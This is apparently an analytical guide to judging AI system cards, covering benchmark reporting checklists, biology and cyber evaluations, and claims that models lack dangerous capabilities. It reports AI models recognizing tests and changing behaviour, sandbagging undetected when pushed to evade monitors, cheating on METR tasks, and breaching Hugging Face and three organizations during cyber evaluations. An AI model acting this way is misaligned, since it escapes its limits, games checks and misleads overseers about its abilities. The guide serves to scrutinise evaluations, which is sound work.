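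The Astra card has a section on use inside OpenAI, which system cards don't always include. OpenAI says that its policy required safeguards even for internal use, that Astra had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and that the company paused work that didn't meet the new rules. The section doesn't give the date staff began using the model or the passing scores for those tests. OpenAI tightened several of these controls only after the Hugging Face break-in, so the section doesn't show that earlier versions had the same protection.

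Companies also edit cards after release, and some edits change the meaning. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its warnings about what the alignment tests can establish and removed a comparison chart it considered confusing. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists an edit that readers could otherwise easily miss. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to one about "all future frontier models". Anthropic said this matched its original promise in the Opus 4.5 card, which readers can look up.

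Some companies make their edits less visible. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page gives one date for each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, although Google first published the card in April. Anyone who plans to rely on a card should save a dated copy.

A card can also go out of date when the company changes the system around the model. Anthropic says the strict cyber filters on Opus 5.5 are temporary while it works to stop them from blocking harmless requests, and it plans to give verified security professionals broader access. Both changes will affect which requests reach the model, so results from September may not describe the product customers use a few months later.

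## Checking how a single evaluation is reported

A release decision explained in a system card usually rests on a handful of test scores. Before asking what a score proves, the reader should check whether the company has described the test well enough for an outsider to judge it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 28 criteria, in six groups, for doing this with benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. The team included staff of METR, GovAI and SecureBio, an organisation that tests what AI models know about biology, and it revised the checklist after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

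Each criterion has a minimum and a longer list for full credit. A card gets half a point if it includes everything in the minimum, and a full point if it also includes most of the rest. The information must be in the card itself, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one place. If a benchmark's designers published human experts' scores in their own paper but the company leaves them out of the card, the card gets no credit.

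### The six groups of criteria

Three criteria concern a test's relevance to a threat. The company should say what kind of attacker and weapon it has in mind and which of the model's abilities would help the attacker, since a biology score has no obvious connection to any of these. It should include a sample question and answer so readers can see how hard the test is. It should also state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test.

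In one of the paper's invented examples, a company decides in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test rules out expert-level ability. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the multiple-choice questions are probably easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores lower than the students is unlikely to have expert-level ability. A score of 60% or more would only be a reason to test further. If the company had chosen the cut-off after seeing the score, it could have chosen one that made its model look safe.

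The largest group, with nine criteria, covers how testers build and grade a test. A card should give the number of questions, their format, the scoring method, and the qualifications of whoever wrote and checked the answer key. If one answer in ten in the key is wrong, a model that gets everything right will score about 90%, and readers may mistake the key's errors for a limit on the model's ability. Six of the nine apply only to open-ended answers, three for human graders and three for AI graders. Human graders can disagree with one another, so the card should report how well they agreed. An AI grader may favour answers from models in its own family, so the card should report whether anyone compared its marks with those of experts.

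To meet the three criteria for elicitation, a report must state the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools, extra training and computing limits that the testers used. These details help readers judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak testing. Even a test with the safeguards off can understate a model's ability. In one of OpenAI's earlier system cards, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemistry or biology tests than the version without them. This suggests that training a model not to refuse can make it worse at the task.

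Under the criteria for model performance, a company should report the average or maximum score, whichever best represents the results, along with the uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under other conditions. The maximum matters because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. Without the requirement to include results under other conditions, a company could report only the most reassuring ones.

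McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions. It averages 52.6% with better software around it, and 63.7% when it also gets more computing time and the testers keep the best of five answers. Human experts average 62% in another of their examples. A reader who saw only the 47.3% would place the model well below the experts, but the 63.7% is level with them. However, the 63.7% may overstate what a novice attacker could get from the model, because a novice has no answer key and may not know which of five answers is best.

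Five criteria cover the human baseline. If the company compares the model with people, it should say how many took part, who they were, how it recruited them, and what time, tools and pay they had. "Expert" can describe people with very different levels of skill, and experts who are rushed or bored will set a low baseline that makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If there is no human baseline, the company should explain why and offer another comparison.

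The last five criteria concern interpretation. The company should state its conclusion, how much each test contributed to it, and what results would have changed it. In another invented example, a company tells two government institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five listed conditions are met, such as beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks. The company should also predict how much better the model might perform within a few months, report any serious internal disagreement, and say how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release, which has sometimes been only hours or days.

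### What a high grade leaves open

STREAM grades how a company reports a test, not how good the test is or whether the result supports a claim that the model is safe. A company could test a model on school biology, describe the test in full detail, admit that it has little to do with weapons, and still score well. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and aim for the card to give an outsider enough information to notice the flaw. A company that runs a careful test but describes it in two sentences could score badly.

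The checklist also can't reveal everything missing from a report. Some criteria apply only where relevant, such as disclosing that the human experts all came from one research group. If the company says nothing, a reader can't tell whether it had nothing to disclose.

The checklist is also not enough for red-teaming or uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance for uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who had run them. Many of them doubted that writing a plan, without any laboratory work, was a realistic stand-in for an attack. Several of the uplift figures that companies have published come from such planning tasks, so even a complete account of one of these studies would leave serious doubt about what it measured.

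McCaslin and colleagues regard a card as giving enough information for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion, which seems too strict for most readers' purposes. The list of what is missing is more useful than the total score, because every omission loses one point however serious it is. A card that omits a forecast of future performance is less complete, but it loses the same point as a card that omits the model version and so may be describing a different product.

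### Three cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. All three were published before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to meet it.

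For most of the tests, two of the three graders worked separately, checking each part of a criterion against the card and writing down their reasons. A single grader did the first pass on Gemini. All three then discussed every judgment, settled most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. The graders had all helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant but may have been inclined to think it mattered. They acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

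Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more cards, and 8 of those were met fully by one or more. No card met the other 7, even partly. The total is 23 rather than 28, apparently because some criteria apply only to certain tests. The three criteria for AI graders don't apply to a test with human graders, and the two for tests without a human baseline don't apply to a test that has one.

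Individual tests did worse than these totals suggest, because different cards met different criteria.

| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, a set of biology research tasks | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests, on virology and weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 |

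A company that copied the best practice for every criterion would have earned eight full points and eight half points, or 12 out of 23 (52%). That is close to the 54% peer ceiling for risk management policies, and here too the companies could have improved a lot by copying one another. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

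Three of the gaps common to all the cards are especially important. None of the cards included an example question, a full description of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic came closest to providing the last by publishing a threshold for each test, but a reader still couldn't tell how many tests, or which ones, the model would have had to fail before Anthropic assigned a higher level of risk.

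These results describe three documents from a few months of 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, so their grades are a poor guide to the same companies' cards today.

### How a missing detail changes the result

Their most striking example is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks the single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer and no others. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

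The question format affects how easily a model can answer correctly without knowing the material. If a question has five options and exactly one is correct, a guess succeeds 20% of the time. If any combination of one or more options could be correct, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible answers, and a guess succeeds about 3% of the time. A model can also get a single-answer question right by recognizing one obviously correct statement, even if it knows nothing about the other four.

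Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have become saturated. That is plausible, but the format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, and SecureBio ran the later tests itself. OpenAI had a good excuse for not following SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after the o3 card came out. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and for another benchmark, ProtocolQA, it clearly explained its change from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. But on virology, the card did not warn that the choice of format could hide a difference between models.

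In the Gemini card, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the new model did somewhat better on all six tests. Without a human baseline, readers could tell that the model had improved, but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores that other researchers had already published. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

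However, one of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the virology test while Gemini took the single-answer version. A reader who looks up a missing baseline should check that the people and the model took the same test. For a public benchmark, this information is usually in the original paper, so a careful reader can still find the omitted evidence with some extra time.

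Readers can't see the questions in a private test. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 reports a test of 33 private questions on biological weapons and the steps that make them usable. Without an example question, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or how detailed its answers had to be.

Readers can at least work out how precise a score on 33 questions is. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a score of 60%, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/33), or about 8.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, or roughly 17 points, so a score of 60% is compatible with a true success rate of about 43% to 77% on questions of this kind. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 370 questions.

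This matters most when a score is close to a cut-off. Suppose a company rules out an ability if a model scores below 60% on a 33-question test. A model whose true success rate is 65% would score below 60% about 24% of the time, and so appear to lack the ability.

Repeating the test does not solve the problem, because the runs show only how consistently the model answers these 33 questions, not how it would do on 33 others. If a model gives the same answers in all ten runs, the scores will be identical and the company might report no variation. A reader who finds an error bar in a card should therefore check whether it reflects variation between runs, between questions, or both.

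### Applying the criteria to newer results

SecureBio published its own report on two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it tested in April 2026. The table applies a few of the criteria to the report's opening summary, and the last column lists questions to check in the body of the report. This is an informal reading, not an official STREAM grade.

| Criterion | What SecureBio states in its summary | What to check next |
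|---|---|---|
| Model version | Two pre-release checkpoints, with access from 2 to 9 April | Whether either matches the released model and, if not, how their abilities differ |
| Safeguards | Filters on biological content in the programming interface were off | Whether the model still refused questions because of its training |
| Performance | At or near the top on tests of expert knowledge; strong but less conclusive on tasks the model carries out itself | The scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs |
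| Human baseline | Above all expert human scores on the knowledge tests | How many experts took part, in which fields and under what conditions |

The summary describes the testing conditions well. It states that outsiders had the model for about a week and that a filter didn't lower its scores. The phrase about expert scores is less clear, because it could mean that the model beat the experts' average on every test or that it beat every individual expert, which would be a much stronger result.

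Either way, the knowledge tests can't be used to argue that GPT-5.5 lacks expert knowledge, and the human baseline is less useful than it was. In 2025, adding expert scores showed how good Gemini was. Once a model scores above the experts, their scores provide no scale for measuring how far above them it is or how much the next model improves.

Companies can then compare a new model with an older one, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. McCaslin and colleagues allow comparisons other than human baselines, but for full credit the company must justify the comparison and describe its main uncertainties. The Opus 5.5 card would get no credit for evidence that appears only in the Mythos 5.1 card.

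They also warn that such comparisons can hide a gradual rise in danger. If five models in a row each score 4 points more than the one before, a company can truthfully call every step modest, even though the fifth scores 20 points more than the model the series started from. A reader should compare the new model with the last one that the company judged on direct evidence.

McCaslin and colleagues called STREAM "version 1" and thought it would be fairly easy to extend to subjects such as cybersecurity. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) have since addressed reporting for benchmarks in general. They list STREAM among the earlier frameworks and object that most such proposals have not been put into practice. They built a tool that gathers published results automatically and applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark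 and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

Most of these results don't concern weapons, and an automated tool may miss a setting that a company describes elsewhere, so the figures don't show that biology sections leave out as much detail. Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party, which bears more directly on how far to trust an unexplained score. In about half of the cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5%, the threshold the researchers had set.

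More detail may not help readers understand a test. For a card with ten biology tests, STREAM could require as many as 185 answers, with 18 about each test and five about the card as a whole. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria and that a company can state shared details once. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposal for standard reporting, recommends comparing short and long versions to see whether readers can find the test conditions and recognize unsupported claims. Such a trial would be a better guide to the right length than the number of criteria a company meets.

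### Details that could help an attacker

Companies have serious reasons to leave some things out. A question about making a pathogen more dangerous may contain useful instructions, and a description of how testers got past a filter shows others how to do the same. Even a harmless-looking result can draw attention to a promising method. Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because later models may be trained on them and then score well from memory.

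These concerns justify fewer omissions than they might seem to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* gives the early views of the industry group's member companies on what to publish, what to share with trusted experts and what to keep private. The public category includes the general method, the models tested, the human baseline, the main findings and the study's limitations, though the forum makes exceptions for some dangerous results. The category also includes one example question for each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. A member company that publishes no example therefore falls short of its own group's recommendations. Publishing one question also exposes future models to very little of a private test.

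The case for secrecy is stronger for elicitation. A detailed account of the tools and training that brought out a model's best performance could help competitors and people who want to misuse the model. The forum places these details in the category for trusted experts, but notes that many experts wanted them to be public. It suggests that companies might instead publish general information, such as the number of hours that testers spent. This would show readers how much work went into the testing, but not how good the work was.

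If some details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the company show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that party in the card. For example, the institute could confirm that it had read the full elicitation procedure and that the procedure followed best practice. The card then loses no points for omitting the details.

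This is a sensible compromise, but a reader learns almost nothing from a statement like "We reviewed the methods." A useful statement would cover what the reviewers saw, what they checked and whether they disagreed with anything. It also matters whether the company could have stopped them from disclosing a disagreement. SecureBio follows published principles for independence and transparency, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It has also released reports separately from the developers whose models it tested. A reader still has to trust the reviewer's judgment, but no longer has to rely entirely on the company that wants to release the model.

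How much a company can reasonably keep secret also depends on the result. Some of the experts the forum consulted argued that companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details of the test to check that claim, and if it is true, the details are less likely to help an attacker. A company that has found a dangerous ability has better grounds for publishing little more than the level of risk.

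## Judging a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability rests on a test that the model failed, or at least did not do well enough on to worry the company. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer make this claim about their leading models at the lower levels of biological danger, where they rely on safeguards instead, but they still make it at the higher levels. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic argued that the model's weaknesses limited its ability to replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons, and that the model was "far from substituting" for the company's own researchers.

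Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The test measures the ability that would make the model dangerous.
2. The testers got the model to do its best.
3. The model scored below a level that the company had fixed beforehand.
4. Nothing in the test setting distorted the score.

If all four hold, the model probably lacks the ability. A reader who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure that all four hold (0.9⁴). If one fails, the model may still be harmless, but the test gives little reason to think so.

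### Evidence for each premise

To show that a test is relevant, a company has to connect it to a way of causing harm. A low score is most informative when the test is easier than the real task, though a high score on such a test is weak evidence that the model can do the real task. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically scored tests favour clearly defined tasks and so overstate what models can do in messy real work. If he is right, those tests give stronger support to claims that a model can't do something, because a model that fails a clearly defined task should do even worse in real work.

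METR has tried to close this gap with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are decent evidence that the models can't yet run a research programme alone, but much weaker evidence about misuse, because a human partner can supply the judgment the models lack.

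Evidence of good elicitation includes results from a version trained without refusals, several attempts per task, suitable tools, and a comparison with the best score achieved outside the company on the same test. If outsiders got a higher score from the same model, the company's score isn't the model's best.

To check that the cut-off was set in advance, a reader needs a document that predates the result. Even a policy written in advance can define a capability level without saying what test score would show that a model has reached it. For example, one of the two ways a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI set this criterion before it tested Astra, but no benchmark score corresponds to it, so someone at the company still had to decide which results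 would count.

Evidence that the test setting did not distort the results comes from people reading the records of the runs. The system card should state how many records they read, how often the model refused, cheated or appeared to recognize the test, and whether anyone confirmed that the test environment worked as intended.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support the companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. The scores often looked high, and the companies rarely explained why those scores still indicated safety.

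He took his biology examples from three system cards published that spring. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have put them at its High level. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting for o3. OpenAI said one was close to saturation, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. OpenAI did not explain what result would have put the model at the High level.

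Google DeepMind reasoned that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon. That judgment apparently came from open-ended testing, but the company published only six multiple-choice scores. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous but the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was not, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker. As Stein-Perlman objected, a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous.

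He found similar gaps in cybersecurity. OpenAI said its models didn't do well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles, yet its Deep Research model had solved 70% of them without internet access. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed tests on two of three simulated networks, and the company reported only that Opus 4 showed "generally higher performance" on all three. He was less critical of Google DeepMind, whose model scored low enough on cyber tests to suggest that it wasn't dangerous, though the company gave no cut-off.

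He had the clearest numbers for his complaint about elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 with the older version. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for that version was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two versions. Anthropic replied in its system card that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a reader should take the lower score as the limit of the model's ability.

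The number of attempts allowed mattered as much. Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because developers can usually improve a 10% success rate easily. It later used a single try for its AI research tasks. A model with a 10% success rate would pass about 65% of the time under the ten-try rule and 10% of the time with a single try.

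Readers who replied to Stein-Perlman disagreed about whether the scores were too low or too high. One claimed that Sonnet 4 could already find unknown security flaws, and that anyone who got less from it was testing badly. Another defended the high cut-offs because the tests don't demand long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can beat experts on them and still be of little use in a real project. That is a fair reason to set a cut-off above the experts' score, but the company has to state it. The same commenter agreed that Anthropic's silence about its reasoning was a problem. He also couldn't see why Anthropic would treat only one of the two models as dangerous if the tests showed so little.

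Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would change what companies did. The record on this has since improved. After OpenAI determined that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, it tightened its controls and paused internal work that didn't comply with them.

### Which complaints still apply

Several of his examples are out of date because they concerned the claim that a model couldn't help novices with known weapons, which the companies no longer make about their leading models. OpenAI has also narrowed its claims of inability in AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company determined in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol had not.

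Companies now give more of their reasons for such claims. The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise in which teams used the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for novel weapons.

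This is a better argument than any of the three from 2025, because a reader can see which weakness the verdict depends on. Mowshowitz accepts the verdict but objects that Anthropic didn't say what higher feasibility score would have changed it. A 5 might have been enough, or an 8, or Anthropic might have pointed to some other weakness. The teams also reported significant problems with their products and tools, which weren't necessarily caused by the model. Better software might have raised the scores, so the exercise is weaker evidence about elicitation than about the quality of the model's ideas.

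Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, which includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. In Anthropic's favour, the estimate was for a newer internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability. Faster research also need not speed up progress by the same factor, and the threshold concerns progress. The claim that the pace has not doubled is therefore defensible as a best guess, but hard to defend as a confident finding when the estimate is so close to 2 and its range extends to 3.

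### Saturated tests

A saturated test, one where the model already scores above any useful cut-off, can't support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. The company then has to find a harder test or decide without one. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a set of biology questions was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic left this warning out of its next card and simply reported that its models were below the threshold on those questions.

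The problem has spread since then. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 100% on one cyber benchmark and that the company could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress in that field. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research are also "getting harder to measure".

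Without a usable test, the company's staff have to judge whether the model has the dangerous capability. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its employees. Their judgment has some value, because people who work with a model every day see failures that a short test would miss. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's method "vibes" but thinks it mostly leads to good decisions. However, outsiders can't repeat the method, and the people judging the model work for the company that wants to release it.

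Staff often state their judgment as a comparison with an earlier model, as in the cards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In May 2026 Anthropic likewise wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Such statements rely on the verdict about the earlier model, so they are only as good as the evidence for that verdict.

If a company gives no cut-off for a dangerous capability, the weaknesses it names in the model can partly serve as one. A reader can list the weaknesses in one system card and look for them in the next. For example, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 shared several of Mythos 5.1's disqualifying weaknesses, which leaves open the possibility that it had improved on others. If a new model has overcome most of the listed weaknesses and the company's verdict stays the same, the company should give a new reason for it.

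### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave better than usual. It may also deliberately do worse at a dangerous task than it could (sandbagging).

Anthropic's most recent figures concern behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, the company used tools that read a model's internal states as well as its words, and an AI judge scored each automated audit record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made.

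| Model | Share of audit records scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) collects these figures from Anthropic's card and objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Some of the choices may have made no difference to safety, so the 43% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved better than usual in 43% of the audits.

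These percentages are not comparable with the 9.6% that OpenAI reported for Astra, which counts only suspicion that the model wrote in its reasoning. Written suspicion can fall while awareness stays high. According to a passage of the Opus 4.6 card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that model put awareness in writing less often than the previous model, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more written awareness than in earlier models but "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

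OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about how a grader or monitor will treat the model's work, and "oversight gaming" for when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The figure for oversight gaming deserves more weight, though OpenAI cautions that it can measure only what appears in the written reasoning.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a test. If the runs are independent and resemble real use, the 95% upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour is about 3%. Now suppose it recognized 40 of the runs as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 60 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 5%. If it recognized 95, the remaining five would leave a limit of about 45%. Test awareness at today's reported levels may therefore modestly weaken the evidence from a large test, while near-total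 awareness would make the same clean result almost uninformative.

A model could hide a dangerous ability by sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it does mean that the lack of detected sandbagging is weak evidence that none occurred.

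The results for GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard it is to judge whether a model lacks a dangerous capability. It scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology, but a little higher on those for the Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts judged the model weak at thinking up threats. The new model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that it detected the tests and was less inclined to do well, deliberately or not.

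That is possible, but there are also ordinary explanations. The outside groups may have measured different skills, and small declines can come from chance or from training that makes a model more cautious. To help tell these apart, OpenAI could train a copy of the model on similar tasks and test it again. If the scores jumped after very little training, the model probably already had the ability. OpenAI could also suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, rerun the tests and publish the difference.

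### Three time horizons for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is the clearest case of a scoring rule deciding a result. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes skilled people. On these software tasks, METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR could treat the cheating in three ways:

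| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks. It solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If METR discards the six, the rate is 50% but rests on only four tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so the same runs would put the horizon below the length of these tasks under the first rule and above it under the second.

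None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants honest work, but it is less suitable for an inability claim, because a model that took a shortcut hasn't shown that it couldn't have done the task properly. Counting it as success credits the model with solving a problem that it avoided, although finding the shortcut may take skill. In Sol's case, discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

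Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares METR's numbers to the readings of a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots. The sensible response is to distrust the scale, and METR said it considered none of the numbers a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. This was probably the best available judgment, but the time horizon no longer supports it. Arguing from the trend also assumes that the new model isn't an exception, which is one thing a test should check.

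METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max makes a sounder case. It named the two dangers it was considering: automated AI research, and models that copy themselves and operate without permission. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range, just under six hours, is far shorter than a research project. METR also argued that the model was a small step from one it had already examined, with no important change in its design, its training incentives or what it could access. Because the measurement and this argument both support the conclusion, moderate errors in the measurement would not overturn it.

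The rule for handling cheating matters more when a model cheats often. In December 2026, Gray Swan reported cheating rates for 25 test scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 to 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of rule would barely change an average score at a rate of 0.8%, but could determine most of it at 62.8%.

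A low measured rate of cheating is reassuring only if the testers would have caught the cheating. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate from one set of tests may not apply to another.

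### Faults in the test setting

A careful company will mention elicitation, cut-offs and cheating, so a reader can ask about them. But even the company doesn't know about some faults when it publishes. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cyber evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, also during a cyber evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. METR investigated the Hugging Face case and reported in August that the models seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

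These events make some published cyber results harder to interpret, because the scores could be too high or too low. A model that reaches systems outside the exercise might find help there and score too high. It might instead attack the wrong target, fail the assigned task and score too low, even though it had shown a more worrying ability than the test was designed to measure. The second error is the more dangerous one when a company claims that its model lacks a capability. The disclosures don't prove that any particular published score is wrong, but they do mean that a system card's description of a test as isolated is evidence only of what the company intended, unless someone checked.

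The disclosures also affected conclusions that did not depend on a cyber score. Anthropic cited them as its reason for no longer rating its alignment risk "very low". The Claude Opus 5 system card had relied on that rating. It came out six days before Anthropic's announcement, and even a careful reader could not have predicted the change from it.

Less dramatic faults can go unnoticed for weeks too. OpenAI took 19 days to correct the scores from Astra's misconfigured health test. Before relying on a particular score, a reader should check the card's change log and look for later incident reports from the company. It also helps if another group has run a similar test on its own systems, because two groups that build their tests separately are less likely to make the same mistake. Outside tests can still contain errors, as AISI's hardened cyber range did when it was misconfigured.

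## Judging a claim that the safeguards are sufficient

Until spring 2025, the leading AI companies justified releasing their models mainly by arguing that the models couldn't give anyone dangerous help. Within a few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons. They released these models anyway, arguing that their safeguards would prevent misuse.

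The testing also changed. OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute tried to get around the company's biology safeguards from May 2025 until GPT-5 launched that August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again.

Low scores on dangerous tasks no longer settle the matter for such models. A reader needs evidence that determined attackers fail.

### What the company has to show

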